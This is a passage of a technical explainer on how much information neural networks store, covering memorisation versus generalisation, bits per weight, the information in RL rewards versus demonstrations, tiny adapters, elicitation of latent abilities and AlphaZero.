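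For larger models, the evidence is indirect. Random sampling is infeasible, and language models normally don't fit their training text exactly, so researchers would first have to decide what loss counts as a fit. Larger models also tend to be both wider and deeper. The theorems of Alexander and colleagues, which vary width and depth separately, suggest that one of these changes increases the architecture's contribution and the other decreases it.

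## How much of what a model stores is structure and how much is memorised data?

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that an overfitted network contains more information than one that generalises well, because it lies in a smaller region of weight space. A worse model can therefore contain more bits. Measuring how much a network has learned about its task requires separating the bits that help on new cases from those that only record the training examples.

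### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of every one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs with a random one, then trained image networks on them with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of networks trained without weight decay or random cropping, two common defences against overfitting.

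| Network | Random labels: training | Random labels: test | True labels: training | True labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100.0 | 9.78 | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| AlexNet | 99.82 | 9.86 | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| Three fully connected layers | 100.0 | 10.48 | 100.0 | 52.39 |

Guessing is right 10 per cent of the time on this task. A larger network trained on ImageNet with about a million random labels from 1,000 classes still got 95.2 per cent of its training labels right.

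A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them. Blier and Ollivier's prequential code used 45,300 bits to describe both the true labels and a network that was 93 per cent accurate on new images. The network that memorised random labels therefore contains over three times as much information as the accurate one, even though it is useless for classifying new images.

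Large networks didn't have a high training error on random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that they should have if their architecture and the defences against overfitting effectively limited them to simple functions, which had been one explanation for why they generalise. The experiments don't rule out a bias towards simple functions among all those a network can compute. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), they show that guarantees based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks can't generalise.

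Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, but their test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew. A single network can contain both useful structure and memorised noise, and the total number of bits isn't enough to work out the proportion of each.

A network can learn something useful even from randomly labelled images, because the images themselves aren't random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments that trained networks first on randomly labelled photographs and then on new ones. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, even when the new labels were real. In other cases it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

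### How many bits fit in a weight

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data to measure how much a language model can store. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Encoding a sequence with a model that has learned nothing takes all 704 bits. If encoding it with a trained model takes only 4, that model has stored the other 700.

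The saved bits must be in the weights, because a two-part description of the model and the data can't be shorter, on average, than the entropy of the data. Morris and colleagues added up the savings over all the sequences and repeated the test with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity.

The small transformers in the paper were each trained for a million steps. At 16-bit precision, the models in the main table stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight, with a range of 2.86 to 3.94. The paper's headline figure is 3.6. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. One model with 6.86 million weights, which take up 110 million bits as a file, could store 25.1 million bits of data, enough for about 36,000 of the random sequences. These are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not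 find the best way to store the data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured models' capacity for facts instead. They invented people with random names, birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers, and wrote short biographies of them. Each person's details contain about 47.6 bits, and the name adds a few more, depending on what fraction of the 160 million possible names is in use. With 10 million people, that fraction is one in 16, so each name adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits and the whole population takes about 516 million bits.

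Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's loss on the names and details alone to calculate how much of this information it had stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the best stored about 1 bit per weight. At 2 bits per weight, a model needs roughly 258 million weights to learn all 10 million people. A model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

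Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits had almost no effect on the stored facts, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. Capacity for useful facts also fell twentyfold when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times. Putting a special token before the useful passages, much like the name of a trustworthy website, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

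### Why one figure is 2 and the other 3.6

Morris and colleagues count every bit of every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li leave out what the model learns about grammar and phrasing. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to recognise the same fact in many different wordings, which probably takes some capacity.

The amount of training also differed. A million steps with 2,048 sequences each is about 2 billion sequences in total, so each sequence in a dataset of 36,000 appears about 57,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped at 1,000 appearances per fact. They doubt that further training would raise the capacity much, but going from 100 to 1,000 appearances had doubled it.

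Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the figure of 2 from the losses of models trained at 16-bit precision, and tested quantisation (rounding the weights) separately. Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe the figure as an estimate made by quantisation.

Other measurements suggest that the number of bits stored per weight is not a universal constant. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the method of Morris and colleagues and reports only 0.78 bits per weight for a family of tiny transformers trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a lower bound of 2.00 for an adapter on one language model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of models whose weights are secret, and treats 2 to 4 bits per weight as the plausible range. That range makes the size estimates uncertain, because a model that stores 14 billion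 bits of facts would have 7 billion weights at 2 bits each but only 3.9 billion at 3.6.

Stored facts can also be hard for a model to use. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models on a single fixed biography of each person, repeated 1,000 times. These models stored nearly 2 bits per weight, like the others. But in earlier work, they had found that models trained this way can recite the text but almost never answer questions about it, even after further training on questions about other people. Models that had seen each fact in many wordings could answer such questions. Two models can therefore store the same number of bits about the same facts but differ greatly in their ability to answer questions about them.

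### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Ordinary text contains patterns as well as random detail, so a model can save bits on a sentence without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly completes "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" because it can do arithmetic. To allow for this, they compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. The memorised part of a text x is

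max(0, log₂ (p(x | model) / p(x | reference))).

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If it takes 230 bits with the trained model, the memorised amount is zero. Morris and colleagues call this amount unintended memorisation, and they count the rest of the trained model's information about the text as generalisation.

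The split between generalisation and memorisation depends on the reference models, which were trained on far more text. The capital of France, which appears all over the web, counts as generalisation because the reference models have learned it too. A fact from one obscure page is more likely to count as memorisation, even if it is true and useful.

They trained models on sets of 64-token passages from web text, after removing duplicates. Models trained on small sets memorised the passages almost completely and could complete any of them exactly from the first 32 tokens. As the set grew, the measured memorisation eventually fell. The loss on new text rose as the size of the data approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the data exceeded it. With the largest sets, the models completed training passages exactly about as often as passages they had never seen, so prediction rather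 than recall explained the exact completions.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) likewise warns that measures that ignore generalisation may greatly overestimate memorisation. A more rigorous test, which it calls counterfactual memorisation, compares models trained with and without a passage. If both predict the passage well, it can be predicted without being memorised.

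Morris and colleagues also used the ratio of capacity to data to predict how well someone could tell from the loss whether a passage was in the training set, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They tested the formula on a model with 1.56 billion weights, far larger than those used to fit it. They predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 for three sizes of training set and observed 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. This is good evidence that the ratio matters, at least for average passages.

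They suggest that a full model has to share information between examples, and that this leads to generalisation. But limited capacity can't be the only cause of generalisation. The small Inception network has 1.65 million weights, so at even 1 bit per weight it could store the 166,000 bits of CIFAR-10 labels ten times over. Trained on the true labels, it still classified 86 per cent of new images correctly. Language models trained on the usual amount of text also seem to have unused capacity, since Qiu and colleagues can describe close copies of them in about 1 bit per weight.

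Generalisation can come before memorisation. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) follows models that learn to fill in hidden characters in text. At first the loss fell on both training and new text. Then the two losses diverged, and the models began to reproduce training text. The number of steps before this happened grew in proportion to the size of the training set. This doesn't conflict with Morris and colleagues' results, because they compare fully trained models across different amounts of data, while these experiments follow training on a given dataset over time.

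### Reading the same text again

Qiu and colleagues measured how a model's description length changes as it trains repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Their code follows the whole training run, so it can register information that builds up gradually. They used this length in their bound on the loss on new text, which adds a complexity penalty to the training loss.

The training loss kept falling with each pass over the data, or epoch, but the penalty rose faster, so the best guarantee came after about one epoch. Repeated passes made the description longer without adding data, whereas training on fresh text increases both.

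For example, suppose there are 50,000 possible tokens and the description grows from 5 million to 10 million bits. The main term of the penalty then rises from 0.37 to 0.75 nats per token. The guarantee gets worse unless the training loss falls by at least 0.38 nats.

Training past the first epoch could lower the actual loss on new text after the bound starts to rise, because the bound is only an upper limit on that loss. We also can't tell from the code whether the extra bits describe individual passages or patterns that the model missed in the first epoch.

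Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 appearances of each fact to reach full capacity, but in their main experiments the wording changed nearly every time, so those appearances came from less than one pass over the text. Repeating a fact in new words is quite different from repeating the same words, so this result need not conflict with the previous point.

### Learning from a single example

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner often needs to memorise training data to do well on new cases. He counts a label as memorised if the model gets it right when the example is in the training set but probably wouldn't otherwise. A label memorised in this sense can still help the model with similar examples.

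His argument starts with the fact that many datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings. In a set of n photographs, some kinds will appear exactly once. A few of these each make up about one in n of all photographs, so they will probably appear again in new ones. Others are so rare that they will hardly ever appear.

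A learner that has seen only one example of each kind can't tell which kinds will appear again. If it ignores them all, it fails on the ones that do, so it has to memorise all their labels, including many that will never be useful. It also has to memorise wrong labels, provided that labels are usually right and it has no better evidence about that kind of example.

Feldman turns this into a lower limit on error:

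expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong,

where τ is the expected frequency, in new data, of a kind that appeared exactly once in training. He works through a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses these labels gets nine-tenths of them wrong. This adds about 7 percentage points to a best possible error of about 15 per cent.

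As evidence, he cites differentially private training, which strictly limits how much any one example can affect the model. In one study, it reached 98 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2 per cent for ordinary training, and 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8 per cent. These gaps fit his theory, but private training usually also adds noise to the learning process, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

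Feldman's argument concerns labels, which are small. The one-off labels in his example come to about 28,000 bits. The argument doesn't explain why a model would need to store the details of a whole photograph or document.

### Storing details that don't matter

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that some tasks require this too. In one of them, every example is a string of bits. Each kind of string has fixed values at certain positions, and coin flips determine the rest. The learner trains on strings labelled with their kind, then has to identify the kind of a new string.

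Suppose there are 3,000 kinds of string, with one training example of each, and every string has 10,000 bits, of which 400 are fixed for each kind. A new string agrees with the training example of its own kind at all 400 fixed positions and about half of the other 9,600, or about 5,200 in total. It agrees with an unrelated example at about 5,000 positions, with a standard deviation of 50. The match with the right example is four standard deviations above that average, and the expected number of unrelated examples that match as well is only about 0.1.

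The learner can't save space by storing just the 400 fixed positions, because a single example doesn't reveal which they are. If it stores a random half of each string instead, the right example is only 2.8 standard deviations above the average, and about seven unrelated ones would be expected to match as well. The learner therefore has to store a great many random bits that are irrelevant to the task.

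In general, Brown and colleagues consider n examples of d bits each. They show that for some tasks, any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible must satisfy

I(X;M|P) ≥ c × n × d,

where X is the dataset, M the model, P the true distribution of the data and c a positive constant. The condition on P removes everything the model has learned about the task itself. A fixed fraction of the whole dataset therefore ends up in the model as irrelevant detail.

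The result is stronger for a second task, predicting the next symbol of a noisy string. As the learner approaches the best possible accuracy, it must store nearly everything about the examples that are the only ones of their kind, which are a large subset of the data. They make up about 37 per cent of the dataset if there are as many equally common kinds as examples, so the theorem doesn't imply that a learner must store nearly all its data.

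For a fixed distribution, this is the mutual information that Xu and Raginsky use to bound overfitting. If a model stores a tenth of the bits in its dataset, their bound on the generalisation gap exceeds 100 per cent once each example has more than about 29 bits. On these tasks, the bound is useless for the most accurate learners.

Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers and neural networks on synthetic data from the first task. They then tried to reconstruct the one-off examples by querying the trained models, and on average recovered over 97 per cent of the bits.

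### How much memorisation real tasks require

More data reduces the need to memorise. In the example with 3,000 kinds, a second string of the same kind would differ from the first in about half of the irrelevant positions, showing that those positions aren't fixed. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) proves that the required memorisation for this task falls roughly as d/2²ᵏ, where k is the number of examples of one kind, so each extra example cuts it by about three-quarters. In a version where the examples are scattered around a centre in a bell curve, it falls only as d/k, so five examples reduce it to about a fifth.

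It is less clear whether these theorems describe real datasets. Brown and colleagues assume that different kinds of example are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also says it is unclear how far the results extend to more typical data.

Real models do store irrelevant details. Feldman and colleagues cite an estimate by Nasr and colleagues that at least 0.852 per cent of the training data of an early version of ChatGPT could be extracted, including personal addresses. But this doesn't show that the model had to store those details to be accurate.

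*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also be useful when a model combines them. For instance, a model that has seen each of two rare words only once might understand a sentence that contains both, even if no training text did.

Some evidence suggests, however, that much of the text a model memorises verbatim is unnecessary for ordinary use of language. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes Memorization Sinks, a training method that Ghosal and colleagues developed in 2025. The method activates a separate set of neurons for each training sequence. Memorised text collects in those neurons, which makes it easier to remove without harming general language ability. But Feldman's argument concerns rare cases, and a test of general ability could easily miss a loss of accuracy on those.

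## Does fine-tuning add new structure or bring out what is already there?

Language models usually go through two stages of training. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, producing a base model. Fine-tuning then adapts the base model to particular tasks with far less data. If a model fails at a task before fine-tuning and succeeds afterwards, fine-tuning may have taught it something new, or it may only have brought out an ability the base model already had. Researchers call the second case elicitation. Test scores don't distinguish the two, because a hidden ability and a missing one can give the same score before fine-tuning. The distinction matters for safety, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* points out, because people with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a hidden ability.

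The two main ways to fine-tune are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on written demonstrations, one token at a time, as in pretraining. In RL, the model writes its own attempts and receives a reward for each. For maths and programming, the reward is often 1 if a program accepts the answer and 0 if not. The update then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.

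### Bits per demonstration and bits per reward

A demonstration offers information at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward comes once per attempt and contains at most 1 bit. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast calculates how both amounts depend on p, the model's chance of giving the right answer. Seeing the right answer supplies log₂ (1/p) bits. Finding out whether an attempt passed supplies, on average,

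p log₂ (1/p) + (1 − p) log₂ (1/(1 − p)) bits.

If the model is right once in 100,000 attempts, seeing the answer supplies 16.6 bits and marking an attempt supplies about 0.0002. At one in 100 the figures are 6.6 and 0.08, and at one in two they are both 1. If a question has only one right answer, the mark can't contain more information than the answer, because anyone who knows the answer can mark the attempt. The essay says that rewards supply more than answers when p is above a half, but the two formulas aren't directly comparable. The first covers only the case where the right answer is the one to which the model gave probability p, while the second is an average over passing and failing. Averaged over every answer that might be right, seeing the answer supplies at least as many bits as the mark.

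The gap between pretraining and RL in information per token grows with the length of each RL attempt. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens supplies at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less. For tasks that take a million tokens, it is 3 million times less.

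Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he estimates has about 10¹² weights and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. He counts about 30 bits of storage per weight, but measurements of whole models suggest a capacity of only 2 to 4 bits per weight. Such a model could therefore keep at most 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token, which makes the ratios about ten times smaller but still enormous.

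These figures are upper limits, as Ord says, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Partial credit can raise the limit for rewards. The bits also differ in value, because whether a solution works is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely is. Ord guesses that RL produces deep ability in the areas it covers but fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. His calculation doesn't test this, because it counts bits regardless of their subject.

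### Rewards as a description of the update

LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, freezes a model's weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the new matrix is W + BA. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but its rank-1 adapter has only 8,192.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues found that rank-1 adapters did as well in RL as training every weight. They had expected this because an adapter can store much more information than the rewards provide. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion weights made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. At 1 bit per attempt, the rewards contain at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the model has 3 million trainable numbers. In supervised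 fine-tuning on large datasets, however, small adapters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

Thinking Machines Lab also give a proof for policy-gradient methods, the type of RL described above. The update from one attempt is G = S × A. Here S is the direction that would make the attempt more likely, and A, the advantage, is a single number that depends on the reward. Once the model has written the attempt, S no longer depends on how the attempt will be marked. By the data processing inequality,

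I(G;R | history) ≤ H(A),

where R is the unknown rule for giving rewards and the history is everything that happened earlier in training. If A can take only eight values, an attempt supplies at most 3 bits about the rule. If every attempt fails, A never varies and the model learns nothing. Other kinds of RL can get around the limit, for example by training the model to predict what it will observe as well as the reward.

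The same count also limits the length of the shortest description of the trained model. Suppose a receiver has the base model, the problems without their answers, the training code and the seed. The receiver can generate the same attempts as the sender, so the sender only has to transmit the marks. The trained model can therefore be described exactly in at most 320,000 bits, plus a constant, even if training changed all 8 billion weights. A list of the correct answers would also be enough. If each answer is a whole number below 1,000, the list takes about 100,000 bits, and further attempts at the same problems don't make it longer.

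### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made adapters far smaller than rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix by

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V describe the main directions of W itself and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the v's, and many matrices can share the same ones. With enough sharing, 13 numbers control the whole network. At 16 bits each, they take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

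They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had some fine-tuning, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With 13 trainable parameters, RL raised accuracy on held-out problems from a stated baseline of 76 per cent to 91, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95 per cent and supervised fine-tuning 84.

The baseline is doubtful. A table in the same paper lists the 7-billion-weight model at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and a 3-billion-weight model at 76.0. If 88.2 is the right comparison, the 13 numbers added about 3 percentage points instead of 15, and supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. The two scores for the 7-billion-weight model could also come from different prompts or different ways of reading the answers.

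The other tests in that table are better evidence that tiny adapters work, because the model started with more room to improve. These runs used harder training problems. Training 13 numbers raised the average score over six maths tests from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2. So training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the full improvement, and training 196 gave 87 per cent.

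On GSM8K, the model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, so the rewards from these 90,000 attempts contained at most 90,000 bits. If the model succeeded 76 per cent of the time, each result supplied at most 0.8 bits, which lowers the maximum to about 72,000. The adapter could store only 208 bits, less than 0.3 per cent of that, so most of the reward information was either redundant or lost. Rewards are redundant when thousands of them favour the same change, such as writing out more steps before answering. Choosing the best of seven learning rates adds less than 3 bits to the 208.

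Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning needs larger adapters than RL because it trains the model to reproduce every token of a demonstration, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. In RL, the model writes many versions of an answer, so irrelevant wording varies while the useful features are rewarded repeatedly. This is plausible, but the demonstrations also came from outside the model, and their style may have suited it badly. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts would help separate the two explanations.

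Morris and colleagues theorise that the knowledge was already in the model and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. Other findings in the paper fit this. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5 per cent of their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in maths, so the theory may not apply to tasks where a model lacks the relevant facts.

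### What the two methods store

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* measures both an adapter's capacity and how much of that capacity training uses. On a small language model, adapters trained to memorise random tokens stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable number, compared with 3.95 when every weight could change. The amount also depended on where the adapters were placed. Those on the layers that process each token separately stored 3.06 bits per number, while adapters of about the same size on the layers that combine information from different tokens stored 2.03.

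The study then trained the same type of adapter on three-digit addition, using either supervised fine-tuning or RL. The base model got 77 per cent of new sums right, and both methods raised this to about 94. To measure memorisation, the study calculated how much better each adapter compressed the answers it had trained on than new ones, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. Although the two methods reached about the same accuracy, supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, more than three times the roughly 57 bits stored by RL.

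In another test, the training data contained secret two-digit codes that the model couldn't work out from the question. The model stored 92 per cent of their bits under supervised fine-tuning and none under RL. The study's explanation is that during RL the model hardly ever sampled the right code, so it was rarely rewarded for one.

The study's figures suggest that a shortage of information isn't the only reason the RL runs learned so little about the codes. For each code that appeared 64 times in the data, the model made 1,536 guesses during training, of which between 0 and 10 were right. One rewarded guess is enough, in principle, to identify a code. But even for the code the model guessed correctly ten times, the number of bits needed to encode the answer fell by only about half a bit. The RL runs used a tenth of the learning rate of the supervised runs, so their updates were probably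 too small to store a code after a few successes.

The limit of 1 bit per reward is an average over passes and failures. If a model has a one in 500 chance of guessing a code, an attempt supplies about 0.02 bits on average, but a success supplies 9. RL can therefore make a model memorise answers that it already produces often, as it did to some extent with the sums.

### Excess description length

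*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes a measure of how much a model learns in fine-tuning that helps on new examples. It starts with the prequential code, which encodes each training answer just before the model trains on it, and subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost under the final model:

EDL = Σ log₂ (1/Pₜ(answer t)) − n × (final loss per new example, in bits).

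The prequential heuristic subtracts the final model's loss on the training data instead, and so gives credit for memorisation.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 examples each, and both end with a loss of 0.3 bits per new example. The first starts at 3 bits per example and drops to 0.3 after ten examples, so its losses add up to 30 + 297 = 327 bits. Subtracting the 300 bits that 1,000 examples would take at the final loss leaves an EDL of 27 bits. The second improves gradually and averages 0.9 bits per example, so its EDL is 900 − 300 = 600 bits. The first pattern suggests elicitation and the second suggests teaching, although the final losses are the same.

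If the labels are random, nothing a model learns from them helps on new examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* gives an expected EDL of zero in this case, provided the final model does no worse than chance on new labels. A model that memorises random labels may become confident in wrong answers, which raises its loss on new examples and makes the EDL negative.

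The same work argues that one example can remove a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one gives "yes" for a certain question. The label "yes" then identifies that rule and removes 10 bits of uncertainty. But this should happen only once in 1,024 cases, so the label removes about 0.01 bits on average. A yes-or-no label can never supply more than 1 bit on average. One example is more likely to be enough when the base model has already narrowed the options to a few. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single demonstration may show which kind of answer is wanted.

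Teaching can produce a different pattern if a task requires many separate pieces of knowledge. With 100 equally common concepts, a learner needs about 519 random examples on average to see them all. Until then, each new example may help more than the last, because the model can't do the task reliably with pieces missing. Loss can also drop at the start just because the model is learning the answer format, so the work recommends scoring only the tokens of the answer itself.

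*Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested the measure on several model families and on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes a few bits from a single example produced a large fraction of the best score. A related study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half the performance gap.

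A low EDL doesn't by itself prove that an ability was already present, because a better learning algorithm could learn a new skill from fewer bits. If every quick improvement counted as elicitation, the finding would be true by definition. *Bits That Count* reports controlled experiments in which the patterns depended on whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. These experiments are stronger evidence than the learning curves alone.

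### Giving the base model more attempts

Another way to look for a hidden ability is to let the base model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model's pass@k should catch up with the RL-trained model's as k grows.

Suppose a base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. RL raises the chance to 80 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to 0.01 per cent on the second. With one attempt at each problem, the average chance of success is 40 per cent for the trained model and 1 per cent for the base model. With 256 attempts at each, the average chance of at least one success is 51 per cent for the trained model and 92 per cent for the base model.

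*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate run, RL training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

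Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest school-level problems and found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. A program is also unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. When the trained models' outputs were made as varied as the base model's, the gap shrank but did not close.

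Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. Their direct evidence is that the base model gives high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems. They also leave open whether much longer training would eventually enable a model to do more than its base model can.

By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation, did better than their base model at every number of attempts. This fits the bit count, since a demonstration can contain steps that the base model would almost never produce.

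Later papers dispute how general the result is. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). RL then helped the models learn to combine functions, and they could use this skill in new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models before and after RL, allowing up to 512 attempts. When a model had first learned the component skills of recalling facts from memory and using facts from the prompt, the RL-trained version stayed ahead of the original throughout. When it had not, the two were level by 32 attempts. RL can apparently produce new combinations of skills a model already has, though researchers set up the required skills in advance in both experiments.

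*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how this could happen without any new knowledge. If a problem has 50 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time solves it about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 61 per cent of the time. The paper counts this as a new capability because the base model would fail even after extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution, so some limit on the number of attempts is necessary. That limit is partly a matter of choice, and the 50-step ability would count as new with a limit of 256 attempts but not with a limit of a million.

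RL also needs some successes to start from. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work by Foster and colleagues showing that, in many cases, RL can succeed only if the base model already gives the desired answers enough probability. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay similarly argues that a model that always fails gets no information from its rewards. It cites AlphaGo, a system for the board game Go, as a case where RL did discover a new strategy. AlphaGo played against versions of itself, which kept its chance of winning near one half, so each result was informative.

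Better training problems might therefore extend what RL can achieve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems near the limit of a base model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses RL to consolidate what it has learned. This improved results for three model families, both when the models had one attempt at each problem and when they had 256. But the teacher's guidance supplies information beyond the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards alone would have been enough.

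### A short message and a large codebook

An update of a few hundred bits can make a large difference to what a model can do, because a short message can select something large if the receiver already has it. For example, 1 bit is enough to choose between two encyclopaedias. For someone with the base model, 208 bits pick out one of about 4 × 10⁶² adapters, each of which produces a complete language model with billions of weights.

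When an adapter is trained to store random tokens, the base model has nothing relevant to select. In the adapter study, an adapter on a pretrained network stored no more random tokens than one on a network with random weights, once training could also adjust the overall scale of the outputs. At 11 bits per token, 208 bits can hold about 19 random tokens. That is too little to hold the English and arithmetic needed for word problems, so those must have come from the base model.

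*Neural Thickets* gives a reason so few bits can be enough. In large, well-trained models, weight settings that are good at a particular task are common enough near the pretrained weights to find by random sampling. In small or poorly trained models, they take up a negligible part of the space around those weights. If one random change in 1,000 makes a model good at some task, Bernstein and Yue's counting argument implies that about 10 bits are enough to describe such a change.

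However, a short description doesn't always mean that the ability was there before training. AlphaZero's rules, code and seed are enough to reproduce the trained network, but the network started with random weights and became good at the game only during training. The 320,000-bit limit in the MATH experiment has the same weakness as evidence of elicitation, because a receiver would have to redo the training to use the description.

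The 13 trained numbers are better evidence, because a receiver can add them to the base model almost immediately and get a much better maths model. But the tuned model may solve long problems that the base model would almost never solve, if the 13 numbers make each step slightly more reliable.

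## Can a model learn more than its data source contains?

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, random weights and no games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v. A tree search uses these outputs to explore promising continuations and returns an improved set of move probabilities, π. The program picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends, and the rules then give a result z of +1, 0 or −1. Gradient descent lowers

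(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c|w|²,

which moves v towards the actual result and p towards the search's probabilities. The last term keeps the weights, w, small.

Training took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. After about four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none of the 100 games in their match. It also found the 12 most popular human openings by itself. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the rules take up a few hundred bytes and that the network has tens of millions of weights, and they ask where the information came from.

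### Five accounts of AlphaZero

If training adds nothing to its inputs, then the rules of chess already contain everything a model learns from them. The rules determine the best move in every position, and a short program can find it by minimax, which works back from finished games, assuming each side plays its best move. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why someone who knows the rules can still play badly. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. A machine that examined 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years to examine them all.

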